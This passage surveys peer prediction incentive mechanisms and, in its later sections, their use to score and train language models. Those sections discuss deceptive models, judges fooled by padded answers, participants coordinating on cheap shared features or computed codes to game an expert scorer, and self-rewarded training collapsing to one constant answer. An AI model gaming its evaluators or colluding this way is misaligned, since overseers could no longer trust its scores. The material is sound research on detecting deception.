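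Kong describes another rule, which guards against fewer kinds of misreporting but needs only four tasks, however many possible answers there are. It pays, on average, the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix. People can't gain by mixing relabelled answers with random ones, but they may gain by merging answers. For example, an essay grader with an honest partner would earn 0.018 by reporting honestly and 0.025 by merging the four grades into two.

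### Choosing reports for several tasks together

The determinant mechanism's guarantee assumes that the tasks are alike and independent, and that each person uses the same strategy for all of them. Frongillo examines what happens if people see several tasks before they report on any. Honesty is still a best reply as long as the others use one strategy for every task. But if Ben always reports 1, 2, 1, 2, Ann earns zero on average by being honest and 1 by copying his pattern, so honesty is no longer dominant. Two visitors who both use the pattern earn 1 each, about 26 times what honest visitors earn, so the mechanism isn't informed truthful either. As under correlated agreement, shuffling the tasks separately for each person removes the gain.

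Frongillo's proof also implies a shortcut that matters when visits take effort. With four restaurants and an honest partner, Ann's average payment is zero whatever she reports, unless she has found two restaurants noisy and two quiet. She can therefore stop as soon as two visits have given the same result, and report the opposite for any restaurant she hasn't visited. She then makes about 2.5 visits on average instead of four, and earns as much as if she had visited all four and reported honestly. Bigger batches weaken this shortcut, because uneven mixtures of noisy and quiet can then pay something too.

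The tie breaks when impressions vary by degrees. Suppose a grader thinks that both essays in a batch deserve "high". If she reports that, the determinant is zero. She does better to rank the essays in each batch and report "low" for the weaker one, since her partner is more likely to have rated that one "low". Frongillo notes that the mechanism is therefore not truthful in general when people's impressions are finer than the reports they can give.

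## Agreeing on a cheaper signal, and what honest or checked answers change

Mechanisms that compare answers across several tasks pay nothing to people who ignore the tasks. But participants can still save effort by agreeing to base their answers on a feature of each task that they can see at a glance. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, raise this objection with peer grading as their main example. A quick look at an essay reveals its length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes. If students grade on length, their reports vary from essay to essay as honest grades do, so a mechanism that subtracts habitual agreement does not detect the strategy.

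### What an easy feature earns

Suppose visitors report 1 if a restaurant's street number is odd and 2 if it is even, and half the restaurants have odd numbers. Two visitors' reports then always match on the same restaurant and match half the time on different ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts matches on different restaurants from matches on a shared one, each visitor earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Honest visitors earn 0.195 and bear the 0.20 cost of looking. Street numbers are unrelated to noise, so a visitor who reported the noise while everyone else reported street numbers would earn zero on average, which makes the street-number equilibrium strict.

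The earlier proof that uninformative strategies earn zero assumed that people randomise separately. It doesn't cover reports based on a restaurant's street number, which works like a coin toss that every visitor can see. Shuffling the tasks makes no difference, since the number stays with the restaurant. The determinant mechanism has the same gap, because its guarantee that honesty is always a best reply covers only reports based on the intended signal. With four restaurants, it pays on average 0.25 for reports based on street numbers and 0.038 for honest reports.

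A feature that is easy to judge may also be related to what the operator wants to know. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe a set of essays in which half are good, half are well written and half are long. Quality and writing match in 80% of essays, while length is unrelated to either. Graders always judge length correctly, but they judge writing correctly 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. The payments below are calculated from these numbers.

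| What graders report | Chance of matching on the same essay | Payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Average information score in the truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Writing | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.146 |
| Quality | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.069 |

The truth serum pays nothing for reports about length, because everyone gives the same answer and correctly predicts that everyone else will too. But it still pays twice as much for reports about writing as for reports about quality.

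A single report on writing matches the essay's real quality 74% of the time, compared with 70% for a report on quality itself. Reports on writing do worse when the instructor combines several of them. The majority of five graders is right about quality 84% of the time if they judge quality and 79% if they judge writing. Adding more graders can bring accuracy close to 100% if they judge quality, but never above 80% if they judge writing.

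### Why the payment rule cannot tell the features apart

Gao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every *universal* mechanism, one that works for any group of three or more without the operator knowing how signals are distributed. If graders' impressions of length have exactly the same statistics as their impressions of quality, the operator receives the same pattern of reports whichever feature the graders use, and pays the same on average. Since length takes less effort to judge, every grader is better off if they all report length.

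An operator who knew the restaurant prior would expect visitors to disagree 30% of the time and could notice that they never do. Gao and colleagues consider it extremely unrealistic to assume that an operator has such detailed knowledge.

Shnayder and colleagues discuss the same problem, with examples such as the colour of an image's top-left pixel and the average number of syllables per word in an essay. They also show that correlated agreement is safe, in that no other feature pays more than the intended signal, if the intended signal's Delta matrix has the largest sum of positive entries. The intended signal's sum is what honest people earn, and any other feature's sum is the most that people could earn by reporting that feature instead.

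To meet this condition, the intended signal has to produce a lot of agreement and vary a lot between tasks. The restaurant example fails it because noise scores only 0.195 and street numbers score 0.50. With two possible answers the sum can never exceed 0.50, so no signal can beat a feature that everyone reads identically and that splits the tasks in half. Allowing more answers doesn't necessarily help. In the earlier example with four grades, honest graders earn 0.215 under correlated agreement, while graders who gave every short essay a 1 and every long one a 4 would earn 0.50. The condition also leaves out effort, so the intended signal has to score higher by at least enough to make up for the extra effort of observing it.

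Participants still have to settle on the same feature. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, concede that a large class might not agree on one, but argue that students who combine several superficial impressions could still arrive at similar grades. This seems plausible, since ESP players converged on obvious words without planning to. Workers who paste their tasks into the same chatbot also share a low-effort signal. A later section describes language models that learn the wrong feature when trained without labels.

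### Checking a random few answers

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose is to have someone trustworthy, such as a teaching assistant, evaluate a random fraction *p* of the items. Participants earn a reward for agreeing with the trusted evaluation when there is one, and a fixed amount otherwise. Nobody's payment depends on the other participants, so there is nothing to coordinate on. A participant makes the effort if

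*p* × (average reward for an honest answer − average reward for a lazy answer) > cost of effort,

where both rewards are for answers that the operator checks.

Suppose a trusted visitor's impressions agree with other people's as often as the restaurant table implies, and the operator uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments multiplied by ten. A checked answer then earns 1.95 on average if it is honest and nothing if it is a street number. If looking costs 0.20, it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 0.20 / 1.95, or about 10%. Honesty is then the best choice whatever other people do.

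Using peer prediction instead of a fixed payment for the unchecked answers would require checking most restaurants. With the same tenfold payments, visitors in the honest equilibrium net 1.95 − 0.20 = 1.75. If everyone reports street numbers, they earn 5.00 for each unchecked restaurant and nothing for a checked one, or 5.00(1 − *p*) on average, so honesty pays more only if *p* exceeds 65%. Removing the street-number equilibrium takes even more checking. A visitor who alone switched to honest reporting would net 1.95*p* − 0.20 and give up 5.00(1 − *p*), so she would switch only if *p* exceeded 75%.

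Peer prediction therefore raises the required share of checks from 10% to 65%, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". With a fixed payment, the checks only have to outweigh the effort, but under peer prediction they also have to outweigh what people earn by agreeing with each other. Gao and colleagues also report that a peer-grading system with checks and fixed payments worked well over three years in a large class.

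### What the comparison assumes

The comparison requires honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium, or the only one. In the restaurant example, the tenfold peer prediction payments already make honesty an equilibrium without any checks. An operator who expects people to be honest whenever honesty is an equilibrium therefore does not need the extra checks.

The theorem also assumes that, ignoring effort and checks, reporting the easy feature would pay at least as much as honesty. Gao and colleagues verify this for mechanisms from twelve papers, but only for a feature that everyone reads identically and that divides the tasks evenly. They point out that participants could always construct such a feature by applying a hash function to each task's description, which turns the text into an apparently random number. Few students would do this, and features without these properties can pay less than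 honesty. If everyone reported whether a restaurant had a garden, and only 10% of restaurants had one, each person would earn 0.18 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.195 for honesty before subtracting effort.

Another assumption is that a participant who expects a check would rather make the effort than report the easy feature. This fails in Kong and Schoenebeck's essay example, where a single judgement of an essay's writing is a better guide to its quality than a single judgement of the quality itself. A check against the real quality would therefore give a higher reward for reporting the writing. Even a grader who had judged both should go by the writing whenever the two conflicted, so reading for quality would never change her answer, and no amount of checking would make it worthwhile.

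Gao and colleagues count only the cost of checks and treat payments as free, which makes sense when the payments are grades or points. Under this assumption, the operator can make fewer checks by raising the payments. If the payments were 100 times the original instead of ten times, checking 1% of restaurants would be almost enough.

Finally, the operator checks answers at random and treats all participants alike. A more selective operator could do better. The 2020 paper cites work by Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown on questions with two answers, in which the chance of a check depends on the reports. Gao and colleagues also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in a tree. Trusted graders check the students at the top, and peer prediction compares each of the other students with one a level up. If checks keep the top level honest, the next level does best to be honest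 too, and so on down the tree. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, even though the graders check only the top level. The scheme requires each student to know which level they are on.

### Later replies

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, set out to "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They ask which scoring method produces a given level of effort for the smallest total payment, when workers can vary their effort continuously and cannot owe money. If workers could owe money, large fines would make even rare checks effective.

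In their model, workers compete for fixed prizes according to their scores. A scoring method is good if a little more effort raises a worker's average score by a lot relative to the score's standard deviation. In their example with two workers, doubling the variance of the scores raises the required prize by 41%. Xu and colleagues cite simulations by Zhang and Schoenebeck in which peer prediction was competitive on this measure with checking 20% of tasks, provided that workers were already making a reasonable effort.

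However, Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report what they observe, and study equilibria in which everyone already makes the desired effort. In their model, workers can slacken a little, but they can't all switch to reporting street numbers. The reply shows that peer prediction can be a cost-effective way to keep a group working hard, but it doesn't answer the original objection about features that take little effort to observe.

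Kong and Schoenebeck try to solve the problem without checks. They assume that people who look carefully also know what a hasty person would say. For instance, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa, and someone who knows it is Maine can predict this mistake. Graders may therefore report both their own verdict on quality and the verdict they would expect from someone who looked only at the writing. The operator can then separate agreement about quality from agreement that the writing explains, and pay more for agreement about quality.

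The essay example shows why this could work. Suppose the operator knew how well each essay was written and used Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule only among equally well-written essays. Graders who judged the writing would then match no more often than chance and earn nothing, while graders who judged quality would still earn 0.05. However, the operator has to know which features are easy to judge, or learn this from a large number of tasks. Graders who used a feature that nobody had thought of, such as the last digit of the word count, might still be paid as if they had judged quality.

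### What a few honest participants change

A trusted evaluator affects the other visitors' incentives in the same way as an honest participant, which raises the question of how many honest participants a crowd needs. Gao and colleagues leave this question for future work. Suppose that a share *h* of the other restaurant visitors are honest and the rest always answer 1.

As earlier sections showed, a visitor who saw 2 should say so under output agreement only if *h* exceeds 0.75. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, ignoring the effort of looking, honesty earns more on average than always saying 1 whenever *h* is above zero, and it is also strictly best after each signal.

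Each report is equally likely to count towards a bonus or a penalty. Suppose that a visitor saw 2. On a bonus task, reporting 2 instead of 1 changes her chance of matching by

*h* × (0.667 − 0.333) − (1 − *h*).

On a penalty task, her partner's report concerns a different restaurant, so what she saw tells her nothing about it. Reporting 2 instead of 1 then changes her chance of matching by

*h* × (0.45 − 0.55) − (1 − *h*).

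Subtracting the penalty from the bonus leaves 0.433*h*. The people who always say 1 contribute −(1 − *h*) to both lines, so their contribution cancels out. For a visitor who saw 1, the same calculation gives reporting 1 an advantage of 0.355*h*.

A small honest minority is much less effective against a crowd that reports street numbers. An honest visitor earns 0.195*h* and someone who reports street numbers earns 0.50(1 − *h*), so honesty earns more only if *h* exceeds 72%, even if looking takes no effort. This threshold is almost as high as the one for output agreement with a crowd that always says 1.

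Some methods compare each worker's answer with an estimate of the correct answer instead of with another worker's answer. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) infers the correct answer statistically from everyone's labels. Its proof that the estimates converge requires workers who do better than chance to outnumber those who do worse, so a small honest minority may not be enough for this method either.

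### When nobody can rule out honesty

Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Epistemological Mechanism Design*, prove that honesty can be the only equilibrium even if honest people are extremely rare. In their basic model, several people all know the true answer, but the operator doesn't. Each person states a probability for every possible answer, and loses money in proportion to the squared distance between their probabilities and other people's. Selfish people care only about the money. Honest people also dislike lying, though perhaps only very slightly.

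Suppose that Ann and Ben both know that a restaurant is noisy, and each states a probability that it is. Each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is honest. A selfish person's best reply is to state the average probability they expect from the other. An honest person goes a little higher, say by 0.01, unless that average is already close to 1. If selfish people state *s* and honest people state *t*, then

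*s* = 0.99*s* + 0.01*t*,

which means that *s* equals *t*. But an honest person always states more than the average unless the average is 1. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to state 1, which is the truth.

The general proof starts from the lowest probability that anyone would give to the truth. If it is below 1, the person who states it must be selfish and must expect everyone else to state the same probability. So she is certain that the others are selfish too, that they are certain of it, and so on without end, which means it is common knowledge that everyone is selfish. Matsushima and Noda show that truth is the only equilibrium exactly when this is not common knowledge. Everyone may even be selfish and know that the others are, as long as the certainty fails at some level.

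This result doesn't contradict Waggoner and Chen's theorem, because their participants care only about payments. The result also depends on the probability scale, because with only two possible reports, a slight preference for honesty would usually be too weak to change anyone's answer.

The result requires people to reason through many steps. If Ann and Ben both start by stating 0 and repeatedly work out their best replies, the selfish answer rises by only 0.0001 per step, so it takes roughly 10,000 steps to get close to the truth.

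Other motives can also pull answers away from the truth. Matsushima and Noda acknowledge that some people may always lie or always give the same answer. They expect reports to stay close to the truth if honesty is the more important motive, but in the example honesty has to be far more important. If each visitor also thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will stubbornly state 0, the selfish answer in equilibrium is only 0.01. Keeping it at 0.50 or above would take at least 50 times as many honest people as stubborn ones, because honest people move only slightly away from the average while stubborn ones ignore it.

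Matsushima and Noda extend the result to private signals with two possible values, if each person thinks another is more likely than not to have seen the same thing. The restaurant example meets this condition, but the earlier example with a rare answer does not. Each participant submits a series of probabilities at once. The payment for the first answer pulls selfish people towards 0.50, while honest people lean slightly towards what they saw. Each later payment rewards a person for predicting which side of 0.50 the others' previous answers fell on. Anyone who thinks another person may be honest therefore leans towards their own signal in the second answer, and this spreads to more people with each further answer. If the series is long enough, everyone's last answer reveals their signal. The proof assumes that participants already have their signals, so it doesn't show that a selfish visitor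 would make the effort to look.

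## Peer prediction used to score and train language models

Random checks need someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and developers may have no such person when they evaluate a very capable language model. A common substitute is to have another model score each answer, say from 1 to 10. But a model can raise its score without improving its answers. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) found that adding the same sentences to every response significantly raised the scores GPT-4o gave. A scoring model weaker than the one it grades may also miss the flaw in a convincing false argument.

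Peer prediction is less demanding for the grader, which only has to forecast one participant's answer after reading another's and doesn't need to know which of them is right.

### Paying for a better forecast

*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) introduced the method that researchers later adapted for language models. The method gives three people different roles. Suppose Ann is the *expert*, Ben the *target* and Cath the *source*, and all three have visited the same restaurant. Ann forecasts Ben's report, then sees Cath's report and forecasts Ben's again. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability Ann gave to Ben's actual report.

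Ann receives the sum of the two scores, and Ben receives nothing. Cath receives the second score minus three times the first. She can't influence the first forecast, so she does best by being honest, which makes the second as accurate as possible. The operator decides at random whether Ben or Cath is the source, so both have a reason to be honest.

The factor of three makes the payments add up to twice the improvement between the two forecasts. On average, this improvement is the mutual information between Ben's and Cath's reports, given what Ann knows. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that it gives a higher total payment than any other equilibrium, apart from relabellings. Their proof assumes that the three share a prior, that every combination of signals is possible, and that each person's signal adds something to what the others know.

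In the restaurant example, the three payments add up to 0.080 on average when everyone is honest. If Ben and Cath always say 1, Ann forecasts this with certainty both times, and everybody earns ln 1 = 0. This result depends on Ann knowing that the others always say 1.

Schoenebeck and Yu suggested that a learning algorithm could replace the expert. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used a language model in this way to score written reviews. The model can estimate how probable one review is given another, whereas a table of probabilities for every possible pair would be impossible to write down. Their first mechanism scores a reviewer by how well her review helps the model predict someone else's. The second also gives the model a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, and scores the review only on what it adds to that synopsis.

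Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's forecasts are accurate enough. They also tested the scores on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with a GPT-4 review lowered the average score, and replacing it with a review by the older GPT-3.5 lowered it more.

### Scoring a model by how well its answer predicts others

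Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to the evaluation and training of language models. Several participant models answer the same question, and each takes turns as source and target. A separate expert model, which can be much smaller, makes the forecasts. The source's score is

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

A program can read these probabilities directly from the expert, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The program feeds the expert the target's actual answer and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to its pieces, once with the source's answer in the prompt and once without. A participant's total is the sum of its scores over all targets and experts.

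In the restaurant example, a source scores 0.279 when both visitors say 1, 0.393 when both say 2, and −0.501 when they differ. Honest visitors average 0.079, which is the Shannon mutual information between their signals.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem states that if all participants and experts share a prior, honest answers and honest forecasts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher score. The proof uses the data processing inequality and assumes that in any other equilibrium the experts know how participants distort their answers and adjust their forecasts accordingly.

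The theorem also states that experts get their highest reward under honesty, but the proof covers only participants. An expert's reward is the sum of its two logarithmic scores, so it is highest when answers are easy to predict. In the restaurant example, it averages −1.30 when visitors are honest and 0 when they always say 1. Schoenebeck and Yu's factor of three compensates for this in the total, but Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor to make the scores more stable. Dropping it didn't affect their experiments, because they didn't train their experts, but it could matter if developers trained experts and participants together.

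The second theorem allows models to have different priors, provided that the participants' and experts' priors come from the same population and don't differ too wildly. Let *K* be the sum of two limits, one on how strongly any two answers can be related and one on how far two priors can disagree about an answer, both measured in logarithms. With *N* possible answers, honesty is an equilibrium to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

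(16*K* / ε) × ln(*K* / ε + *N* / δ).

Suppose a question has four options and everybody gives each option at least a 1% chance, even after seeing another answer. Both limits are then ln(0.97 / 0.01) = 4.57. To ensure with 95% probability that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by deviating, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem doesn't establish whether other equilibria yield higher rewards than honesty.

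### Recovering from training on false answers

For their experiments, Qiu and colleagues combined existing tests into a set of 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Models had to write out their answers even when the original question was multiple-choice. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The only expert, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on pairs chosen by a judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion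 parameters.

The experiment favoured honesty in two ways. Three of the four participants were honest, so an honest answer usually had other honest answers to predict. The pairs were also fixed before training, so the model could not influence the answers it was scored against. The result therefore shows that a tiny expert can pick out better answers from a mostly honest group, but not how several models would end up answering if they kept training on one another's answers.

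### A judge and an expert of the same size

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues instructed copies of the same model to be either honest or deceptive and measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. When the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction scores remained useful when participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and generally became more informative as the size gap grew.

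Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can solve the problem can already predict the target's answer fairly well, so the source adds little. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one does more damage. The pattern also appeared with six participants, half of them deceptive, from three model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

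The scores were much less reliable for judging whether an answer was correct than for detecting deception. The table shows the correlation between scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

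With the 7B expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label reduces the correlation, which may explain why the correlations are small but can't explain a negative one. Averages over whole subject areas gave a higher correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

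The size gap doesn't fully predict performance either. When a 3-billion-parameter expert compared honest and deceptive versions of a 7B model from its own family, Qwen2.5, the honest version scored higher on only 44% of questions. When a 7B expert from the same family compared versions of a 1.5B model, the honest version scored higher on 81%. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so an operator still needs some verified answers.

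### What a constant answer earns

Whether a constant answer scores well depends on how the expert expects the restaurant visitors to behave. The table gives each visitor's average score when the expert knows what the visitors are doing and when it always assumes they are honest.

| What both visitors do | Expert knows | Expert assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Always report 1 | 0 | 0.279 |
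| Always report 2 | 0 | 0.393 |

If the target always reports 1 and the expert already forecasts this with certainty, the source's report doesn't change the forecast. The uninformative equilibrium exists but gives a score of zero, so a participant loses nothing by not playing it. The first theorem describes this case.

An expert that always assumes honesty is in the same position as the centre in Miller and colleagues' mechanism, which calculates forecasts from a fixed prior. The second term of the score doesn't depend on the source's answer, so the incentives are the same as under a logarithmic scoring rule. Jurca and Faltings's theorem therefore applies, and at least one constant answer must score higher than honesty. In the restaurant example, both constant answers do, and both are strict equilibria. If every visitor always said 1 and one switched to honesty, that visitor would average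 −0.072.

Qiu and colleagues tested deceptive answers but not constant ones, so this conclusion rests only on the formula. Their prompts offer some protection against constant answers. For each forecast, the expert's prompt includes three earlier questions with the target's answers, along with the source's answers in the version that includes the source. If the target gave the same answer all three times, even a small model would probably predict it again, and both terms of the score would be close to zero, as in the theorem.

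The examples help less against a shared answer that changes with every question. Suppose two participants answer each question with a ten-digit number calculated from its wording. Before seeing the source's answer, an expert that can't work out the rule gives the right number a probability of about one in ten billion. But the examples show that the target always repeats the source's number, so after seeing the source's answer, the expert can give that number a probability close to 1. The score is about ln(10,000,000,000) = 23, while naming one of four equally likely options can score at most ln 4 = 1.39.

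The participants would again be doing something like coordinating on a restaurant's street number instead of its noise. A weak expert makes such a scheme easier, because strong participants can calculate many things that the expert can't. Models would still have to find a shared rule, and the experiments don't show them doing so. But copies of one model may share habits of phrasing and reasoning without any plan, and these habits can also make their answers predictive of each other.

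### When half the participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a well-informed source can help predict a less informed target, but not the other way round. Probability theory doesn't support this asymmetry if all the forecasts come from a single joint distribution, because

P(target | source) / P(target) = P(source | target) / P(source).

The score for a pair of answers is therefore the same whichever answer is the source. In the restaurant example, it is −0.501 both when the source says 1 and the target says 2 and when the source says 2 and the target says 1. So two participants scored only against each other always tie.

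In a larger group, participants score well if their answers have a lot in common with the others' answers. With two honest and two deceptive participants, comparisons between honest and deceptive answers contribute equally to both sides' averages, so the honest side scores higher only if the two honest answers have more in common with each other than the two deceptive ones do. A single honest participant among three deceivers scores higher only if its answer has more in common with their answers than those have with one another.

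Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers among four participants, all copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when two or three were. With a 360M-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

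Qiu and colleagues also calculated what each participant would have scored by changing only its own answer. With the 360M expert, honest answers scored higher on average than deceptive ones even when the other three participants were deceptive, so widespread deception was not an equilibrium in that test. The first theorem doesn't explain why the small expert did better. Honest answers may have had more in common with the deceptive ones, or the expert's probabilities may have been inconsistent in a way that happened to favour honesty. In the second case, another expert might not have the same advantage.

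The deceptive models had instructions to give convincing false answers, but they didn't agree on which false answer. Models that agreed on one would predict each other much better. Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only participants who deviate alone, and the paper leaves collusion to future research.

### Human reviews and shuffled pairs

Xu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using the same difference of logarithms to measure how much a model's review of a research paper helps predict a human review of it. The human review doesn't have to be perfect. The human reviewer has no stake in the score and isn't trying to match the model, so there is no group that could settle on a constant answer. A generic review that would fit any paper does little to help predict the human review, so it should score close to zero.

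Before the comparison, another model rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that similar phrasing adds less to the score. A variant also subtracts what the expert could predict using the paper's abstract. Neither padding nor rephrasing significantly increased the scores. But the method requires a human review of every paper.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, compare models with each other without needing an expert that can forecast their answers. They show a model two texts and ask whether both respond to the same source, such as the same document. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model correctly identifies, plus the share of different-source pairs it correctly identifies, minus 1.

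This closely resembles Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If the model labels two restaurant reports "same source" whenever they match, it is correct on 70% of the real pairs and 49.5% of the shuffled ones. The score is 0.70 + 0.495 − 1 = 0.195, the same as honest visitors earn under that rule. If every participant gives the same constant answer, real and shuffled pairs look alike, so the score is zero. Unlike a fixed expert, the model doesn't have to predict which answer they will choose.

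Robertson and Koyejo tested whether scores could separate pairs of faithful responses from pairs in which one response was problematic. After they altered the responses to reduce natural variation while keeping the meaning, their scores ranked a faithful pair above a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for judges and 50% for guessing. But they warn that participants could add shared, unhelpful material. For example, a code number calculated from each document would make same-source pairs easy to recognise without improving the responses.

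### Models paid by the determinant rule

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Kong's determinant mechanism instead. One model generates answers, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, label them correct or incorrect. The mechanism scores the three models' labels, and the models gradually adjust how they label to raise their scores. The generator is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the labels.

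After ten rounds of adjustment, the majority's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 87.0%, compared with 78.0%. None of the alternatives rewarded the same three models only for agreeing with each other, so the improvement may come from letting the models adjust to one another rather than from the determinant rule.

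Chen and colleagues prove that the models converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium. This result can only hold in a restricted setting, because the determinant mechanism always has uninformative equilibria as well. Their proof keeps the models close to a reference strategy that is already truthful, so it describes how nearly truthful models stay truthful and doesn't show that models giving constant answers could stop doing so.

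The payment formula suggests that escaping an uninformative equilibrium would be slow. The average payment is proportional to the product of the squared determinants of the two participants' strategies, and a strategy's determinant is 1 for honesty and 0 for a constant answer. If both determinants are 0.1, a small step towards honesty raises the payment only a thousandth as much as the same step would near full honesty. Models that learn in small steps from noisy payments might not learn from such a small difference.

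Chen and colleagues also assume that the models' judgments are independent given the correct answer, because the models run separately. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and the determinant rule rewards shared mistakes just as it rewards street numbers.

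## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A developer with only one model can still use agreement as a reward by sampling several answers to the same question and rewarding those that match. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer. This is output agreement in which all the participants are samples from the same model.

### What majority voting gains

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each question from a language model and treated the most common one as correct. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The training used the test questions without their correct answers.

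Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. It rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of 500 problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions.

Some of this gain is just consistency, since a model that always gives its most common answer is as accurate in one try as it used to be by majority vote. But on another set of competition problems, a smaller model's single answers after training were right over 20 percentage points more often than its majority votes had been before. The votes also improve during training, because what the model learns from one question can help it with others.

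A majority vote that is usually wrong can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's errors were widely scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of the total. If the vote settles on a wrong answer with a 17% share, and another 5% of answers are correct, the remaining 78% are also wrong and correctly receive no reward.

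### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used almost the same reward but trained for longer on larger sets of questions. At first, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as fast as it did with rewards for correct answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every question, along with fragments of unrelated text such as "espionage". A 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7B model collapsed on an easier set of problems when it trained for more than two passes through the set.

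Another group, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), later also found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that models trained this way often improved at first and then got sharply worse. As a model's accuracy fell, it gave fewer different final answers in each batch of questions, until it gave the same answer to every question in a batch and even across batches.

### How the samples coordinate

Zuo and colleagues' algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same question. The push on an answer is proportional to

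(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 12 of 32 answers agree on a wrong number, 10 give the right one, and the rest are scattered. The average reward is 0.375, with a standard deviation of 0.484. The update pushes each answer in the wrong plurality up by 1.29 and each right answer down by 0.77, so the wrong number will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

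Dividing by the standard deviation also gives each winning answer a stronger push when fewer answers agree. The push is 2.65 when the plurality is 4 of 32 answers, and 0.58 when the majority is 24. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak. If all 32 answers agree, every reward equals the average, so the push is zero.

A model settles on the same answer for every question, rather than a separate answer for each, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Making "1" more likely on one question therefore tends to make it more likely on others. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested this with a small model that answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions by naming a letter. Training mostly led to the same letter for every question.

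People who want to coordinate on a constant answer have to guess which one the others will choose. Samples from one model don't, because each update changes all later samples together. However, this doesn't make every small step towards a constant answer profitable. Suppose both restaurant visitors are copies of one model that reports 1 after a fraction *e* of its quiet evenings. Under output agreement they match with probability

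0.70 − 0.30*e* + 0.60*e*².

The reward falls until *e* reaches 0.25 and then rises to 1. Small steps that increase the reward therefore lead back to honesty if *e* starts below 0.25, and to the constant answer if it starts above. Separate visitors face the same threshold, but samples that share weights all cross it at once.

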